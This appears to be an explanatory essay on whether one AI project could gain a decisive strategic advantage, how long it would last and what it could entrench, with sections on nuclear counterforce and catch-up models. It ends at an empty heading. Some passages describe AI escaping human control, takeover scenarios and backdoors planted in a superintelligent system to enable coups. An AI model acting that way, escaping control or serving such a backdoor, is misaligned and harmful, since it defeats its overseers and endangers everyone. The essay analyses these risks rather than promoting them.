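# The First Decisive Lead in AI: How Long It Might Last and What Its Holder Could Make Permanent

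## What a first decisive lead is, and the argument that it matters

A first decisive lead in artificial intelligence (AI) is a position in which one AI project is so far ahead of its rivals that none can restrain it until one of them catches up. An AI project is an organised effort to build the most capable AI, with researchers, computers, data, money and know-how under one direction. A company, a state or a coalition can run one. The leading project is the one with the most capable AI at a given time, and the others are followers. The window is the period in which only one project holds a decisive lead.

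Some people fear, and others hope, that a short lead in AI could have very long consequences. A project that no one could resist for a year or two might use that time to set up something that stayed in place afterwards, such as a monopoly on some class of weapon or a world government on its own terms. Whether that could happen depends on several separate claims, which people who argue about AI races often treat as one.

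### Why AI that builds AI could open a gap

Followers narrow a lead by copying the leader. This spread of knowledge is called diffusion, and it can happen through publication, imitation, hiring, copying of a model's outputs or theft. AI may be a special case because it can do part of the work of making its successor, including writing code, running experiments and producing training data. A project with better AI then also has, in effect, a better research staff.

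The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote the mechanism as a ratio in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom meant the formula to be qualitative, since neither quantity has a unit, but it can still distinguish some cases. If human researchers supply a steady effort and recalcitrance stays constant, capability grows linearly. Once the system supplies most of the effort itself, effort grows with capability and growth becomes exponential. Bostrom called the point where the system's own work takes over "the crossover". If recalcitrance rises in proportion to capability, because the easy improvements came first, growth becomes linear again.

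The same lead in time can mean a modest or an enormous lead in capability. Suppose two projects follow the same path, one six months behind the other. The raw lead, meaning the time since the leader was where the follower is now, stays at six months. The capability gap, meaning how much more capable the leader's AI is on a given date, depends on the shape of the path. If capability grows in a straight line, the gap stays the same size and matters less as both projects advance. If capability doubles every six months, the leader's AI is always twice as capable as the follower's. If it doubles every month, the leader's AI is always 64 times as capable. Catch-up time is the number of months the follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped. It may be shorter than the raw lead if the follower can copy the leader's work, or longer if the follower has too few computers.

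*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes the most extreme version of the idea. Once AI does most or all of AI research, the best available AI sets the pace of progress. Gaps between projects then widen at a growing rate, and a project that crosses this threshold with even a small lead can turn it into one that nobody can close. Shortages of chips or energy might slow the process, though on this view AI could ease them by designing better chips and speeding up their production. The argument assumes that followers cannot get hold of the leader's systems or methods, and that improvements do not become harder to find as fast as the AI becomes better at finding them.

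Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. An intelligence explosion is a takeoff driven by AI improving AI, in which each advance speeds up the next. Bostrom measured takeoff from the point when a machine matches an ordinary adult with the usual information and tools to the point when it vastly exceeds the combined intellect of humanity. He called a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. Later writers have used these labels differently. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the blogger pimpale expects takeoff to last months to years for systems of the present kind, which need long training runs, and calls that "slow", though it is moderate by Bostrom's definition.

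### From Good to Bostrom

The idea that machines might quickly overtake people is nearly as old as the computer. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, Muehlhauser (2012) traces it to the mathematician Alan Turing. Turing thought in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage.

I. J. Good, who had been the chief statistician in Turing's wartime code-breaking team, proposed the mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The paper begins by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, defined as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can.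 Those machines could do the same, causing an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, but no one did.

Good's argument is about humanity and the machine, and does not consider rival projects or who owns the machine. Later writers on the intelligence explosion introduced competition between projects by asking what the first to benefit could do. The novelist Vernor Vinge, who quoted Good in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, brought the idea of the explosion to a wide readership in the 1990s. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of AI safety, argued that a takeoff might last only days or hours.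 His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* starts from Good's passage and analyzes the explosion in terms of returns on reinvestment, or how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. He also coined the term "pivotal act", which pimpale explains as using an AI that one can control to halt every competing project.

A decisive lead might produce what Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, called a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it could control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. The concept is deliberately broad. It covers a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that enforced a few background rules and otherwise left people alone, and a moral code so widely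 shared and well enforced that nobody gained by breaking it.

All of these can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, which is why Bostrom thought a singleton might be good. The danger was that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it. A badly run state today loses people to its neighbours, falls behind them, or has them as a model for reform, but under a singleton there would be no neighbours. Bostrom thought a singleton would more likely than not form eventually, and that one with good enough surveillance might be stable for ever. A decisive lead in AI was one route to it, but a singleton could also form without a winner, through broad political support built up slowly or after a catastrophic war.

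In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asked whether one project would get so far ahead that it had a "decisive strategic advantage", by which he meant technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". He then asked whether the project would use that advantage to suppress its competitors and form a singleton. He answered the first question largely by comparing how long a takeoff would last with the usual lag between rivals.

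The definition sets a high bar. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry points out that domination may require much more than the power to destroy, because the holder may have to be safe from existing and future attacks. The advantage is also relative to the opposition, so a technology that would have been decisive in the year 1000 might not be now. Bostrom's phrase "and other" means that advantages besides technology count too. In *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group on his book run by KatjaGrace (2014), one participant gave the example of the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru, in which a few hundred men with better weapons brought down empires. Others replied that epidemics and large numbers of local allies had also helped the Spaniards.

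### The argument in five premises

The case for taking a first decisive lead seriously runs as follows.

1. One project gets ahead of all the others.
2. Its lead is large enough to be decisive.
3. The lead lasts long enough for the holder to use it.
4. The holder does use it, to entrench something.
5. What the holder has entrenched outlasts the lead.

Entrenching an arrangement means setting it up so that others cannot easily undo it. Each premise can fail even if the others hold, or would have held had it not failed.

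Perhaps no one will gain a decisive lead. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, took the Industrial Revolution as the obvious precedent. It concentrated power in the nations at the technological frontier, but there were always at least a few of them, and they kept one another in check.

A project may also be far ahead and still be unable to impose its will. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, cites the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. The United States was much stronger than its opponents, but each time it failed to get the government it wanted. These wars show that a large advantage isn't always decisive, although they were limited wars and a much larger gap might have led to a different result.

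An advantage that would otherwise be enough to take power can end too soon. A rogue employee who had sole control of a superintelligent system for an afternoon might have enough time if the plan needed only computers, but not if it needed a fleet of drones, which someone would have to manufacture. pimpale therefore proposes asking what the "breakout time" is for every route to domination, meaning how long the actor would have to keep control of the AI.

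The holder may also show restraint, by choosing to limit, share or not use the power that a lead gives. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic weapons, and Bostrom judged that it may have had, or been able to gain, a decisive military advantage. It did not use its monopoly to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. Bostrom listed several motives for restraint, including aversion to risk and the high cost of conquest.

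Finally, an arrangement can fall as soon as rivals catch up. Imperial China protected its silk monopoly by making it a capital crime to reveal the technique or export silkworms. The monopoly held for more than two thousand years, but it depended on other countries not knowing the craft. Once Japan and then Byzantium had silkworms of their own, no Chinese law could restore it. The monopoly was a lead-dependent arrangement, one that lasts only while its maker stays ahead. A self-sustaining arrangement would persist even after rivals had reached the maker's level, and the premise that something outlasts the lead requires an arrangement of this kind.

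The conclusion needs all five premises, so moderate doubts about each add up. If each premise had a 90% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be 59%. At 70% each, it would be 17%. These figures are only an illustration. In practice, the premises share causes. For example, a very fast takeoff would make a lead larger and might also shorten the time the holder needs to exploit it, so someone who expects a very fast takeoff will tend to rate several premises as likely.

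The outcome could still be bad if one of the five premises fails. Mateusz describes how two powers could race for a decisive advantage that neither can reach and end up in a standoff like the Cold War, with better weapons on both sides. The same essay separates the claim that AI could give a superpower a decisive advantage from three others: that the United States could get there soon enough to justify the investment, that it would be good if it did, and that racing is its best policy even after rivals react. The five premises are about what a lead could do, so they don't settle whether anyone should try to get one.

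### The main camps

Amadori and colleagues, who favour international limits on AI, sorted expert opinion into three "doctrines". The dominance doctrine holds that the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI will keep it under control and gain overwhelming superiority, enough to neutralise its opponents easily. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, is a clear example. His essay *The Free World Must Prevail* states that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage". The extinction doctrine largely shares these expectations about speed and power but holds that no one will stay in control of the AI. Yudkowsky is its best-known advocate. The replacement doctrine, the loosest of the three, holds that AI will take over much of the work people do without upsetting the basic order of states and economies. The AI researcher Yann LeCun is an example of someone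 with this view.

Some people expect rivals to stay close. Kokotajlo, who disagrees with them, summarises their view: sudden jumps in technology are very rare, one project is unlikely to out-innovate the rest of the world, and coalitions will form against any frontrunner. They often cite the AI researcher Paul Christiano. In KatjaGrace's reading group, Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive advantage, especially if they took the world by surprise, but he saw little reason to think AI exceptional without such changes. Someone can hold this view and still expect AI to transform everything, as long as it transforms several powers at about the same time. The replacement doctrine instead denies that AI will yield weapons with which one actor could prevail over all the others, no matter who is ahead.

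Many experts hold views that fit more than one doctrine. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has written that democracies may be able to turn superiority in AI into a "durable advantage", which is close to the dominance doctrine. Amadori and colleagues also count his essays as examples of the replacement doctrine. He has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10% to 25%.

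### Who could hold the lead

The holder of a first decisive lead could be a country, which is what people discussing an AI race usually have in mind, but it could equally be a company, a faction inside a company or a government, or the AI itself. Bostrom distinguished the size of a project from the size of the group that controls it. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed about 130,000 people at its peak. They answered to the US military, the military to the government, and the government to an electorate that made up about a tenth of the world's adults.

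An AI project might have no such chain above it, or might break it. Amadori and colleagues warn of "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligent system turns it against the political or military authority over them. An engineer or a foreign hacker could prepare for such a coup by planting a backdoor in the system. The government of the country that won the race might then be overthrown. If the system escaped everyone's control, no human group would hold the lead, and what became permanent would depend on the system's goals.

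The usefulness of a lead also depends on who holds it. A pathogen that killed almost everyone except a chosen few might be a usable weapon for a terrorist group, but a democratic government would never release it. For this reason, pimpale includes political will in the definition, so that an advantage is decisive only if its holder could plausibly bring itself to use it. Bostrom distinguished having the advantage from using it. His definition is easier to work with, because a government can change its mind or lose an election while its lead stays the same.

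## When a lead is large enough to be decisive

A project's lead becomes decisive when the project can compel its rivals, disarm them or stop them from catching up. Leading on every benchmark doesn't by itself give a project that power. pimpale defines a decisive advantage as the ability to halt everyone else's development of stronger technology while continuing one's own. A project with that ability would pull further ahead each year until it dominated, without having to conquer anyone. It might not need violence either. If a treaty set up one international AI project and severely punished countries that broke away, the countries running the project would together hold a decisive advantage.

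Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that there has to be a threshold of the kind people often imagine, a level of AI that gives its owner mastery over everyone who has not reached it. If AI passes through numbered levels of capability, a project at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. The size of the gap would then matter more than reaching a given level first.

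Leads also differ in kind. A project with a military lead has better weapons, sensors or planning. A project with an economic lead has more income and output, which it can turn into military strength if it has the time. A narrow lead covers a single field, such as hacking. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, calls AI with extraordinary abilities in a few areas "spiky". It also observes that leading models have tended to improve at mathematics, coding and writing together. If that continues, the first project to pass a threshold in hacking will usually be the first to pass thresholds in other fields too.

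### Aschenbrenner's Gulf War argument

The best-known argument that a military lead can be decisive starts from the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. The ground war lasted 100 hours. According to Aschenbrenner's essay series Situational Awareness, 292 coalition soldiers and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi soldiers died, and the coalition lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. He attributes the coalition's victory to guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, better sensors, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms, which together amounted to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years.

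Aschenbrenner expects superintelligent AI to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the old pace, a project two or three years ahead would have technology 20 to 30 years more advanced, which was the margin in the 1991 Gulf War. He thinks even a one-year lead might be enough, but at this pace it would equal only ten years of progress at the old rate, so that claim requires faster progress. He adds that a few months might be enough in a rapid intelligence explosion. The leading project could then use superhuman hacking to shut down a rival's forces, or threaten the rival's leaders with small swarms of drones.

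The comparison has two weak points. The coalition fought with weapons its members had spent years building and training with, whereas a project with a sudden AI lead would start with designs. Aschenbrenner's answer is that robot factories would multiply quickly. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, but he argues that the leader could destroy a nuclear arsenal before its owner used it. In his account, better sensors would find the submarines, millions of mouse-sized drones would sabotage the launchers, and the factories would build thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile.

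### Why nuclear weapons set a high bar

A nuclear-armed country deters attack with its second-strike forces, the weapons that would survive a first attack and could do unacceptable damage to the attacker. The United States spreads its warheads among hardened silos, submarines and bombers, while Britain relies on submarines alone. Russia and China also carry some of their missiles on large trucks.

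Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, made the nuclear objection in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. They argue that the outcome of a dispute between nuclear powers depends less on which side is stronger than on which will run the greater risk. A weaker state can therefore hold out on anything it cares about enough, such as its territory or the survival of its regime. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but there are firm limits to what the United States can make Russia do.

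*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes "subnuclear dominance" from a "strategic monopoly". A state with subnuclear dominance could use cyberweapons or advanced drones to get its way on many matters, but its rivals' nuclear deterrents would stay intact. A strategic monopoly would let it neutralize those deterrents. Against nuclear powers, only a strategic monopoly comes close to what Bostrom meant by complete world domination.

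A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic paper, helps to show how reliable a disarming attack would have to be:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the probability that the attack succeeds, D is the attacker's loss from retaliation if it fails, I is the up-front cost of the attack, and V* is the smallest gain that would make it worthwhile. If the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 100 hidden weapons, the probability of destroying all of them is only 37%. Even if I were zero, the gain from victory would have to be 1.7 times the loss from retaliation. For a race to build human-level AI, the paper assumes that no second strike is possible because the leader will dominate in every domain. But Aschenbrenner and his critics disagree about whether a leader could dominate a nuclear-armed follower.

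The formula also treats every failure as total. Winter-Levy describes a long-running dispute over this assumption. Most academics think that if a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons got through, the result would be so terrible that destroying the other nine-tenths would mean little. American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", on the grounds that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A government that took the second view might think an imperfect attack worth threatening, so how large a lead must be to be decisive depends partly on political judgment.

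### What AI would have to do

Govind Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* makes the most detailed argument that AI could meet this standard. It argues that an attacker would have to become able to delay its victim's decision to launch, find and destroy nearly all the weapons that could survive a first strike, and shoot down whatever was left.

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and they are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with one another underwater. One that escaped might carry as many as 200 warheads. AI could help find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined the main technologies and found that AI improves detection only by processing data from passive sonar, which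 listens for a submarine's own noise. He called the gain evolutionary and thought it highly unlikely to threaten missile submarines in the coming decades. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, points out that countries can use the same technologies to protect their submarines.

Pimpale is more optimistic about satellites. Radar can sometimes pick up the wake of a moving submarine, and lasers might detect one within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather, though underwater drones would then have to follow it. Sanchez also considered space-based sensors but found no real improvement. A stronger objection to Sanchez is that a forecast about "the coming decades" could be right about the physics but wrong about the timing if AI speeds up research. Pruet and colleagues imagine a scenario in which, by 2030, AI has made progress in undersea sensing ten times as fast. The navy would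 then face a century's worth of progress every decade, while the submarines it is now planning are meant to serve for many decades.

Mobile launchers look easier to find, because AI is good at detecting patterns in large collections of images and intelligence agencies already have more images than their analysts can study. AI might greatly reduce the area that an attacker had to search and bomb. But the defender has cheap remedies. Lalwani, drawing on work by the analyst Thomas MacDonald, lists decoy trucks, netting over roads and, in a crisis, attacks on the satellites that collect the images. Pimpale suggests that an attacker could avoid these defenses by striking without warning in peacetime, when Russia and China keep their launchers in garrisons.

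Command systems are harder to judge. Winter-Levy thinks cyberattack is the most plausible way for AI to matter here, since it might delay an order to retaliate while other attacks were under way. But the American system alone has more than 150 parts, and some countries have command bunkers 700 metres underground. An attacker also couldn't rehearse on the real network without appearing to start a war. Even cutting off the leadership might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister may have ordered the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system, Perimeter, to trigger retaliation automatically.

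Missile defence would have to stop the rest. A land-based missile takes less than 30 minutes to travel between Russia or China and the United States, and it can release decoys along with its warheads. Pimpale counts 44 American interceptors, each with a 55% chance of a hit. If each targeted a different warhead, they would stop about 24. Winter-Levy mentions plans to spend around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop other means of delivery, such as Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo or a bomb smuggled in beforehand by agents.

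### Whether AI could make the weapons cheap enough

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) accepts that nobody could do all this today, but he attributes that more to cost than to physics. He uses the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other side spends. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker. If AI cut the cost of the interceptor to $100,000 while a rival without such AI still paid $1 million per missile, the rival would have to spend ten times as much as the defender.

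That example needs a hundredfold fall in price, but the same article forecasts only a tenfold fall by the mid-2030s. A tenfold fall would make the interceptor as expensive as the missile, before allowing for misses and decoys. In Pimpale's figures for two rocket companies, research, development and administration make up roughly half to 70% of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. The rest goes on production, materials and parts, so a tenfold fall would need large savings there too. Pimpale thinks these savings are possible because skilled work often makes up most of a part's price. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out its orientation, can cost over $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand.

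Time is harder to save than money. Suppose a satellite network normally takes ten years, six for design and paperwork and four for testing, manufacture and launch. An AI that did the design and paperwork ten times as fast would cut the total to 4.6 years, and even an infinitely fast one would only cut it to four. Pimpale makes the same point with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that once one part of a job is very fast, the slower parts determine most of the total time. An AI that planned better could waste fewer experiments, but it would still have to wait for results. Robots that built more robots would shorten the slow part too, which is why Aschenbrenner's argument relies on them so heavily.

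### Breakout time

A lead is decisive only if rivals cannot catch up or find a counter within the breakout time, the period the holder needs to turn the lead into a working capability. The holder must also keep control of the AI throughout design, production, deployment and training. Pimpale estimates that the breakout time for a disarming nuclear strike is two to five years after a country gains a sufficient lead. His scenario is set in the mid-2030s and assumes AI that can do most office work and programming but may fall short of superintelligence.

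Breakout time also depends on whether the holder works in the open. A visible fleet of interceptors could make a rival give in without a fight, but it would also give the rival reason to start on countermeasures. Secret preparations would avoid that, but the holder would have to attack to gain anything from them, and one spy could ruin the plan. In both cases, a frightened rival might become more dangerous before the holder could use its advantage. Horowitz (2026) suggests that nuclear powers with less confidence in their second-strike forces are more likely to adopt AI in ways that risk escalation at machine speed.

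Defenders do not need to match the leader's AI to lengthen the breakout time. They can build decoys, drive their launchers faster or send more submarines to sea. Pimpale replies that the side with better AI will answer each countermeasure faster than the other side can think of the next. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) supports part of this, noting that countries generally take a very long time to modify their strategic systems. But it adds that the United States has developed many options it never deployed, and that these do not share the weaknesses of its present deterrent. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear weapons will only buy time, and that a state without a comparable AI base will eventually lose its power. That may be true if the lead lasts for decades, but if it lasts a year or two, the weaker state only needs to buy enough time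 for the lead to end.

### Whether institutions set the pace

A leader may have the hardware and still be unable to use it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace of that transformation more than progress in capabilities will. For example, AI may find new drugs quickly, but clinical trials still take years. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues much the same about armed forces, comparing AI to a feast in front of someone whose jaw is wired shut.

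A disarming strike against another country's nuclear weapons would be an extreme case. Officers would have to rewrite doctrine and rehearse thousands of steps without anyone noticing. Lalwani asks what a president would do if told that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with 100% certainty. The president would have to risk the country on a system that no one could test in advance. Kapoor and colleagues also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones, and few tasks would be harder to check than fighting a nuclear war.

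The first of two good replies is that Kapoor and colleagues describe society as a whole, whereas a decisive lead requires only its holder to change. A small project that wanted to break into computers would not need any hospital, ministry or army to adopt AI. Aschenbrenner suggests that the first superintelligent systems might be enough for a decisive lead even before they were widely deployed. This reply is strongest for attacks that need only software.

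The second reply is that the leader's rivals have slow institutions too. Winter-Levy frames the problem as a race between how fast AI progress turns into advantage and how fast threatened states adapt. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, partly because the Soviet Union was slow to make them quieter. This advantage lasted for years, though it never came close to allowing a disarming strike. Slow institutions therefore both delay the leader and leave its rivals exposed, and the net effect depends on whose institutions are slower.

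### Three hard cases

A project that could enter any computer network could shut down a nuclear-armed rival's electricity, payments and ports. That would be enough to coerce many countries. The project could also confuse the rival's early-warning systems. Pimpale, who cites the flaw-finding ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, expects AI to delay warnings or cast doubt on them, but thinks it is unlikely to hack the systems outright. Even then, a submarine commander with orders for such an emergency could still retaliate, and a rival under so broad an attack might conclude that a nuclear strike was coming. The project would therefore have subnuclear dominance at most. Its best chance of a decisive advantage would be to damage the rival's AI work quietly enough, and for long enough, that the rival never caught up.

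A project might have a hundred times its rival's income but no army. If it is a company, its government can tax, regulate or seize it. If it is a state, it still has to turn money into military force. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output, but they have had little success in changing its behaviour on matters it cares about. Wealth does make missile defence easier to afford. If the rival spent 5% of its income on missiles and each interceptor cost ten times as much as a missile, the richer side could buy one interceptor per missile with 0.5% of its income. The interceptors could still miss, however. An economic lead of this size would probably become decisive only over many years, and the rival would see the new factories being built.

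The third project is six months ahead and cannot build hardware quickly. If AI has made military research ten times as fast, it has designs that would once have been five years away. Its rival will have equally good designs in six months, long before the first factory is finished, so the project cannot get Pimpale's two to five years. One important exception is a nuclear-armed state, which could use its AI to search data that its satellites and listening posts already collect, and then aim missiles it already has. Winter-Levy notes that rivals might not know such a breakthrough had happened, so they would have no reason to move their weapons. Even then, leaders would have to trust an untested system with hundreds or thousands of warheads. For a project without an arsenal, six months would be decisive only if a software attack were enough by itself, or if the project could use the time to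 lengthen its lead.

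## How long rivals need to catch up

A decisive lead is useful only while it lasts, so the third premise depends on how fast rivals can catch up. Bostrom compares the length of a takeoff with the usual lag between rivals. If the takeoff is much shorter than the lag, the leader will probably finish it before anyone else has started, but if it is much longer, several projects will go through it at the same time.

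Bostrom tabulated twentieth-century technology races, including races to build bombs and to reach space, to find the usual lag. According to KatjaGrace's summary, the leaders in his examples were a few months to a few years ahead. The Soviet Union, for instance, tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States, even though it had spies inside the Manhattan Project.

A six-month lag could therefore be ordinary, but its importance would depend on how long the takeoff lasts. Suppose AI capability grows exponentially at a steady rate and increases a millionfold during the takeoff, which is about 20 doublings. The follower takes the same path six months later.

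| Length of takeoff | Time for each doubling | Leader's AI compared with the follower's |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 12 months | 1.4 times as capable |
| 5 years | 3 months | 4 times |
| 2 years | 5 weeks | 32 times |
| 6 months | 9 days | 1 million times |

In the last row, the leader finishes just as the follower begins. The figure of a million is arbitrary, but a different one would give the same pattern.

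Bostrom thought that even a rival closely monitoring the leader might need months to change its approach, and a fast takeoff could be over by then. One member of KatjaGrace's reading group objected that a rival with access to the leader's code could simply run it. Another replied that the rival might take a while to accept that its own approach had lost, and that the code might suit only the leader's computers.

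A more basic problem with the comparison is that Bostrom's lags come from a time when people did all the research, while followers in an AI race would have AI to help them too. KatjaGrace points out that before the crossover, most improvement still comes from the rest of the world. The rest of the world is then probably improving at a similar speed. If so, a faster takeoff might also shorten the usual lag.

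### Kokotajlo's argument and his mistake

Kokotajlo's 2019 post, which the research group AI Impacts republished, argued that even a slow takeoff could produce a decisive lead. It started from Christiano's expectation that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times as fast. Kokotajlo thought that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. For example, he would have bet on the Germany of 1939 against the entire world of about 1910. At 10 to 100 times the speed, a lead of between four months and three years would equal a 30-year lead. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology. He gave at least a 30% chance that some project could gain a decisive advantage this way.

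The obvious objection is that one project can't out-innovate everyone else combined. In Katja Grace's reading group, Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world.

Kokotajlo answered with a simple model. In it, projects discover ideas and either publish them or keep them secret. Every project can use all published ideas as well as its own secret ones, so the project with the most secrets has the most ideas to work with and makes discoveries slightly faster than any other single project. Its lead over the second project grows, even though the other projects together discover far more.

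This works only if the project can keep its secrets and afford not to sell them. Kokotajlo thought that leaks and spying would not become 10 to 100 times as common, since they depend on people and institutions. He also expected rich backers to be patient. DeepMind's backer was then accepting losses of about a billion dollars a year.

His illustration slightly overstated the lead. He imagined leaks and spying cutting a one-year lead to six months, which he wrote would be like 15 to 150 years in the Industrial Revolution. At 10 to 100 times the pace of the Industrial Revolution, six months would be like 5 to 50 years, and the lower end of that range is well short of 30.

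A few months later Kokotajlo noticed a much larger error, which he explained in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If the leader has 300 ideas that the follower lacks, and the follower gains 100 ideas a year, the leader is three years ahead. If everyone then works ten times as fast, the follower gains 1,000 ideas a year and closes the same gap in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 3,000 secret ideas.

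Whether the leader's stock of secrets would grow that much depends on where its ideas come from. Kokotajlo compared projects that keep everything secret to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If the leader instead makes only 10% of its new discoveries itself and gets the rest from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance between them then grows only slightly, and the time between them shrinks sharply.

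A general speed-up therefore shortens both the lead a project needs and the lead it has. If the two effects cancel, a fast-moving world is no easier to dominate than the world was during the Industrial Revolution, when no country got 30 years ahead. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a slow takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead in the twentieth century, at least for a project that produced only a small part of the world's progress. In a comment, he said the corrected argument led to "something close to the opposite conclusion".

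He still believed, however, that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough and that such leads were common. He also thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage. He still thought such an advantage was probably more likely than in past accelerations, because leaks and spying would not speed up as much as technological progress. The important quantities are therefore how much of the leader's progress is its own and how quickly the rest of the world can copy it.

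### Gan's catch-up formula

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) used similar quantities in a formal model of a leader and a follower. Each month, the follower's own research adds an amount of capability *a*, and diffusion closes a share *δ* of the remaining capability gap. If the gap is *G*, the follower's total progress that month is *a* + *δG*.

Now suppose that the leader halts when the gap is G₀. Everything the follower gains from then on reduces the gap:

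rate of change of G = −a − δG

The first term stays the same, but the second shrinks as the follower gets closer, because there is less left to copy. The solution to this equation is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ

The follower catches up when G(t) reaches zero. Calling that time T and rearranging gives

e^(δT) = 1 + δG₀/a

The last term, δG₀/a, is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt, which Gan calls u. Taking logarithms gives the catch-up time:

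T = ln(1 + u)/δ

Nobody can observe u directly, but Gan works it out from the raw lead. If the follower was keeping pace with the leader before the halt, both were moving at a + δG₀ a month, so the raw lead was G₀/(a + δG₀) months. Dividing the catch-up time by the raw lead gives

T / raw lead = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u

With no diffusion, this ratio is 1, and a follower six months behind needs six months to catch up. The ratio rises as the follower relies more on diffusion.

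In Gan's main case, the raw lead is six months and the catch-up time is 12 months. The ratio of catch-up time to raw lead is therefore 2, which makes u about 3.9. Diffusion accounts for u/(1 + u) of the follower's progress, or about 80%.

Suppose the follower is 100 points behind at the halt. It has been advancing by nearly 17 points a month, about 13 from diffusion and 3.4 from its own research. It closes 69 points of the gap in the first six months and the other 31 in the next six. By the end, it is gaining little more than the 3.4 points a month from its own research.

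Gan also tries raw leads of four and eight months while keeping the catch-up time at 12 months. The last column, derived from the same formula, shows how long the follower would need if it could copy nothing after the halt.

| Raw lead | u | Share of progress from diffusion | Time needed without diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 15.8 | 94% | 67 months |
| 6 months | 3.9 | 80% | 30 months |
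| 8 months | 1.4 | 58% | 19 months |

The follower with the shortest lag is the weakest researcher. All three followers take a year to catch up, so one that was only four months behind must have been getting nearly everything from the leader.

The formula treats the follower's own research as constant. Gan's full model lets research speed up as compute (computing power) grows and AI improves. It measures progress on a scale from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. At full speed, the leader covers the scale in 18 months, with the second half taking only about three months. The fitted value of δ is 10.6% a month, and diffusion at first provides 81% of the follower's progress, so the results are close to the simple formula's.

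On this path, a six-month lag amounts to about 6% of the scale at the start and would amount to about 71% when the leader finished. The leader's advantage would therefore become far bigger even if rivals stayed six months behind.

### How far the leader can slow down

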